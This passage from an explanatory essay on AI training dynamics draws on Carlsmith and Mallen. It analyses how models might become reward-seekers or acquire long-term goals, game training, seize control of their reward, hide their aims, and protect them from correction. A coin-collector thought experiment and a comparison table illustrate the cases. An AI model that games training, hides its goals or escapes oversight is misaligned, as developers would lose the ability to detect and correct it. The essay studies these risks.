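Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to favour this aim because keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. They cite Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who found that reasoning about graders increased over the o3 training run. The change from an earlier aim could also be small. Carlsmith suggests that a chatbot trained on human ratings might want something like human approval before it knows how the ratings work. Once it learns this, training could shift that desire to the ratings themselves.

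A desire for reward in the current episode is usually understood as bounded, but Carlsmith warns that a model might have a similar, unbounded goal of ensuring that nobody ever edits the record of its reward. This would give it a reason to hold on to power indefinitely. Developers could accidentally encourage this goal by changing the rewards for past episodes.

Reward is also a poor tool for removing the desire for reward, because a model with that desire does whatever the new reward favours. Developers would at least have a good chance of noticing the problem. In his January 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that a reward-on-the-episode seeker may openly take control of its reward signal when it can, since it doesn't care what happens to it after the episode. But training against each sign of this may produce a model that hides its aim better, or one with a different aim that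 is harder to detect.

A model that already knows about reward can still form a long-term goal later, and developers may encourage one. Carlsmith gives the example of training a chatbot to be harmless. If a user asks for help with a bomb, the developers want the chatbot to refuse even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. The training episode may be one short conversation, but the intended goal concerns the distant future.

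He also suspects that training on longer episodes makes beyond-episode goals more likely. A month-long episode gives a model practice at working out distant consequences, even though it doesn't reward the model for caring about the next century. The model could use that skill to pursue a longer-term goal.

If a long-term goal forms in a model that already understands training, the model might protect the goal immediately, before training can correct it. But a model can know about training without yet using that knowledge to pursue its goal, and during that time a mine could still tempt it.

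### Could training lengthen a short-term goal?

Suppose an AI already understands training and helps with scientific work, but also wants to follow its own curiosity during the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. Gradient descent could improve its score by making it care more about the work, or about reward. In another of Carlsmith's scenarios, gradient descent extends this curiosity beyond the episode to all future time. The AI then works hard in training so that it can satisfy its curiosity later, which raises its reward.

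One reason to take this seriously is that so many long-term goals would have the same effect. Carlsmith compares them to restaurants. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. He adds that this reasoning is weaker if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same neighbourhood. Long-term goals may be clustered in this way, because turning a short-term goal into any of them means extending its time horizon.

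By the time a model gains situational awareness, training has already moved it towards goals that earn reward. If the model wants to collect round gold things in this episode, a small correction would make it want gold coins in this episode. That may be easier than making it care about all of time.

Carlsmith mainly doubts whether gradient descent could find the change, because it moves in small steps. Suppose the collector's goal covers the next 10 minutes and it would have to wait a year to escape its developers' control. Extending the goal to 11 minutes gives it no reason to plan for that escape. It may now give up a coin in minute 10 to get two in minute 11, which lowers its reward. Training-gaming becomes beneficial only at a much longer horizon, and the gradient at 10 minutes may not point towards it.

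He makes a similar point about a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems unlikely that a tiny change to the strengths of the man's synapses would make him devote himself to the distant future. If a network's goals are mixed up with its habits and patterns of attention, gradient descent would have to change many of those to change the goals.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as decisive. Eyes evolved by small steps, which can seem just as impossible, and a large network can change in an enormous number of directions. The process would also be easier if one long-term drive, among many others, had already led part of the model to start training-gaming. Each small increase in that part's influence could then raise reward.

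### Reasoning that training never uses

Even if a model acquires a long-term goal and starts training-gaming, more training might gradually remove the goal. Mallen points out in an essay for Redwood Research that such a model needs to reason, as an extra step, that it should pursue reward because this serves its long-term goal, and do something else if that would serve the goal better. If pursuing reward is always the best strategy in training, the exception never affects what the model does, so the extra reasoning might atrophy or never develop. The model would then be a *fitness-seeker*, Mallen's term for a model whose final aim is reward, being deployed, or something else closely tied to being selected.

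The collector might start out scoring well so that it can have more coins later. After a million episodes of never acting on the second half of that plan, it may keep only the habit of scoring well. Similarly, the brick-stacking altruist could forget the charities and keep stacking bricks.

How likely this is depends on whether anything removes the unused reasoning. If the exception never affects behaviour, it has no direct effect on reward, so the gradient doesn't directly remove it. It could still fade as training changes the weights for other purposes. Some training methods also shrink all the weights a little at each step, which tends to remove parts that don't help increase reward. The reasoning may also hurt performance, since Carlsmith notes that a model that keeps checking for a chance to escape uses effort it could have put into the task.

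Mallen also limits the argument. A model that forgets why it wanted to score well might become an *influence-seeker*, which wants to be the model that developers deploy and will give up reward to do so. If training rarely requires that sacrifice, the willingness to make it could fade too. Tests before deployment may keep that willingness useful, but they do the same for the reasoning of a model with a long-term goal. The argument therefore favours reward-seekers over models with long-term goals, but gives no reason to expect influence-seekers instead.

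After training, a model's goals could change in the opposite direction. Mallen thinks that if a reward-seeker also has a small long-term goal and reflects on what it wants, the long-term goal is somewhat likely to come to dominate. Wanting high reward now gives a model little reason to make sure it still wants reward later. The concept of reward is also hard to apply in situations very unlike training, such as when the model fully controls its own reward.

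### Knowledge and goals that grow together

Language models probably don't fit either order neatly, since they keep learning about their situation while training shapes their aims. Carlsmith mentions that situational awareness and a beyond-episode goal could develop at the same time, but doesn't analyse this case separately. He thinks it would be especially hard for the reward from training-gaming to lead gradient descent to create both together, though they could still develop at the same time for unrelated reasons.

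In this mixed case, the period for correction would fade out gradually. Suppose that the collector wants coins over all time and recognizes a fraction *s* of the mines as part of its training. It declines those and digs the rest, so its average loss per episode is

3*α*(1 − *s*) coins.

When *s* is 0.9, this loss is a tenth of what it was when the collector recognized none of the mines. Training can reduce the loss further by weakening the desire for later coins or by increasing *s*. The collector earns 3 more coins when it recognizes a mine and declines it than when it digs, so training can reinforce the recognition. The mines could therefore narrow the collector's goal and also make the collector better at hiding what is left of it. If *s* is close to 0 at the start, there is little recognition to reinforce, so mines are most useful early.

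The model's aim could also be mixed. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who wants good performance reviews partly because they are enjoyable and partly to earn money and keep the job. A model might similarly want reward both for its own sake and as a way to get more coins later. A motive that reduces reward will tend to weaken, but these two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as scoring well serves both.

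### The orders compared

The table uses the mine as the test wherever the model's goal concerns coins. The goals listed are the likely ones given the arguments above, but a different network might generalize differently.

| Order of events | Likely goal | Can training still correct it? | What developers would observe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal first; the model doesn't know about other episodes | Coins, with no settled time limit | There is no reward signal for or against a limit yet | It picks up coins and has no reason to dig |
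| Goal first, then knowledge of other episodes but not of training | Possibly coins over all time | Yes, if mines are common enough | It digs |
| Goal first, then knowledge of training | The same goal, which the model may now protect | Probably not with reward alone | It declines mines in training but may dig when it thinks its goal is safe from change |
| Knowledge first, then a desire for reward | Reward in the current episode | Reward changes its behaviour more easily than its aim | Its behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, and it may seize control of its reward |
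| Knowledge first, then a long-term goal | Varies, such as understanding the universe | Only until the model starts to protect the goal | It may briefly trade reward for later gains, or show nothing unusual |
| Knowledge and goals together | A mixture of short-term and long-term aims | Partly, and less as it recognizes more of the tests | It digs some mines and declines others |

A collector that digs at first and later stops would be hard to interpret. Training may have limited its goal to the episode, or the collector may have worked out that training would change its goal if it dug. Developers could learn more by leaving mines out of training and offering them only to saved copies of the model. Digging would then never be penalized in training, so if later copies stopped digging, a penalty couldn't be the reason. The goal might have drifted, or the collector might have begun to protect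 it. But by leaving mines out of training, developers would also lose the chance to correct the goal while correction still works.
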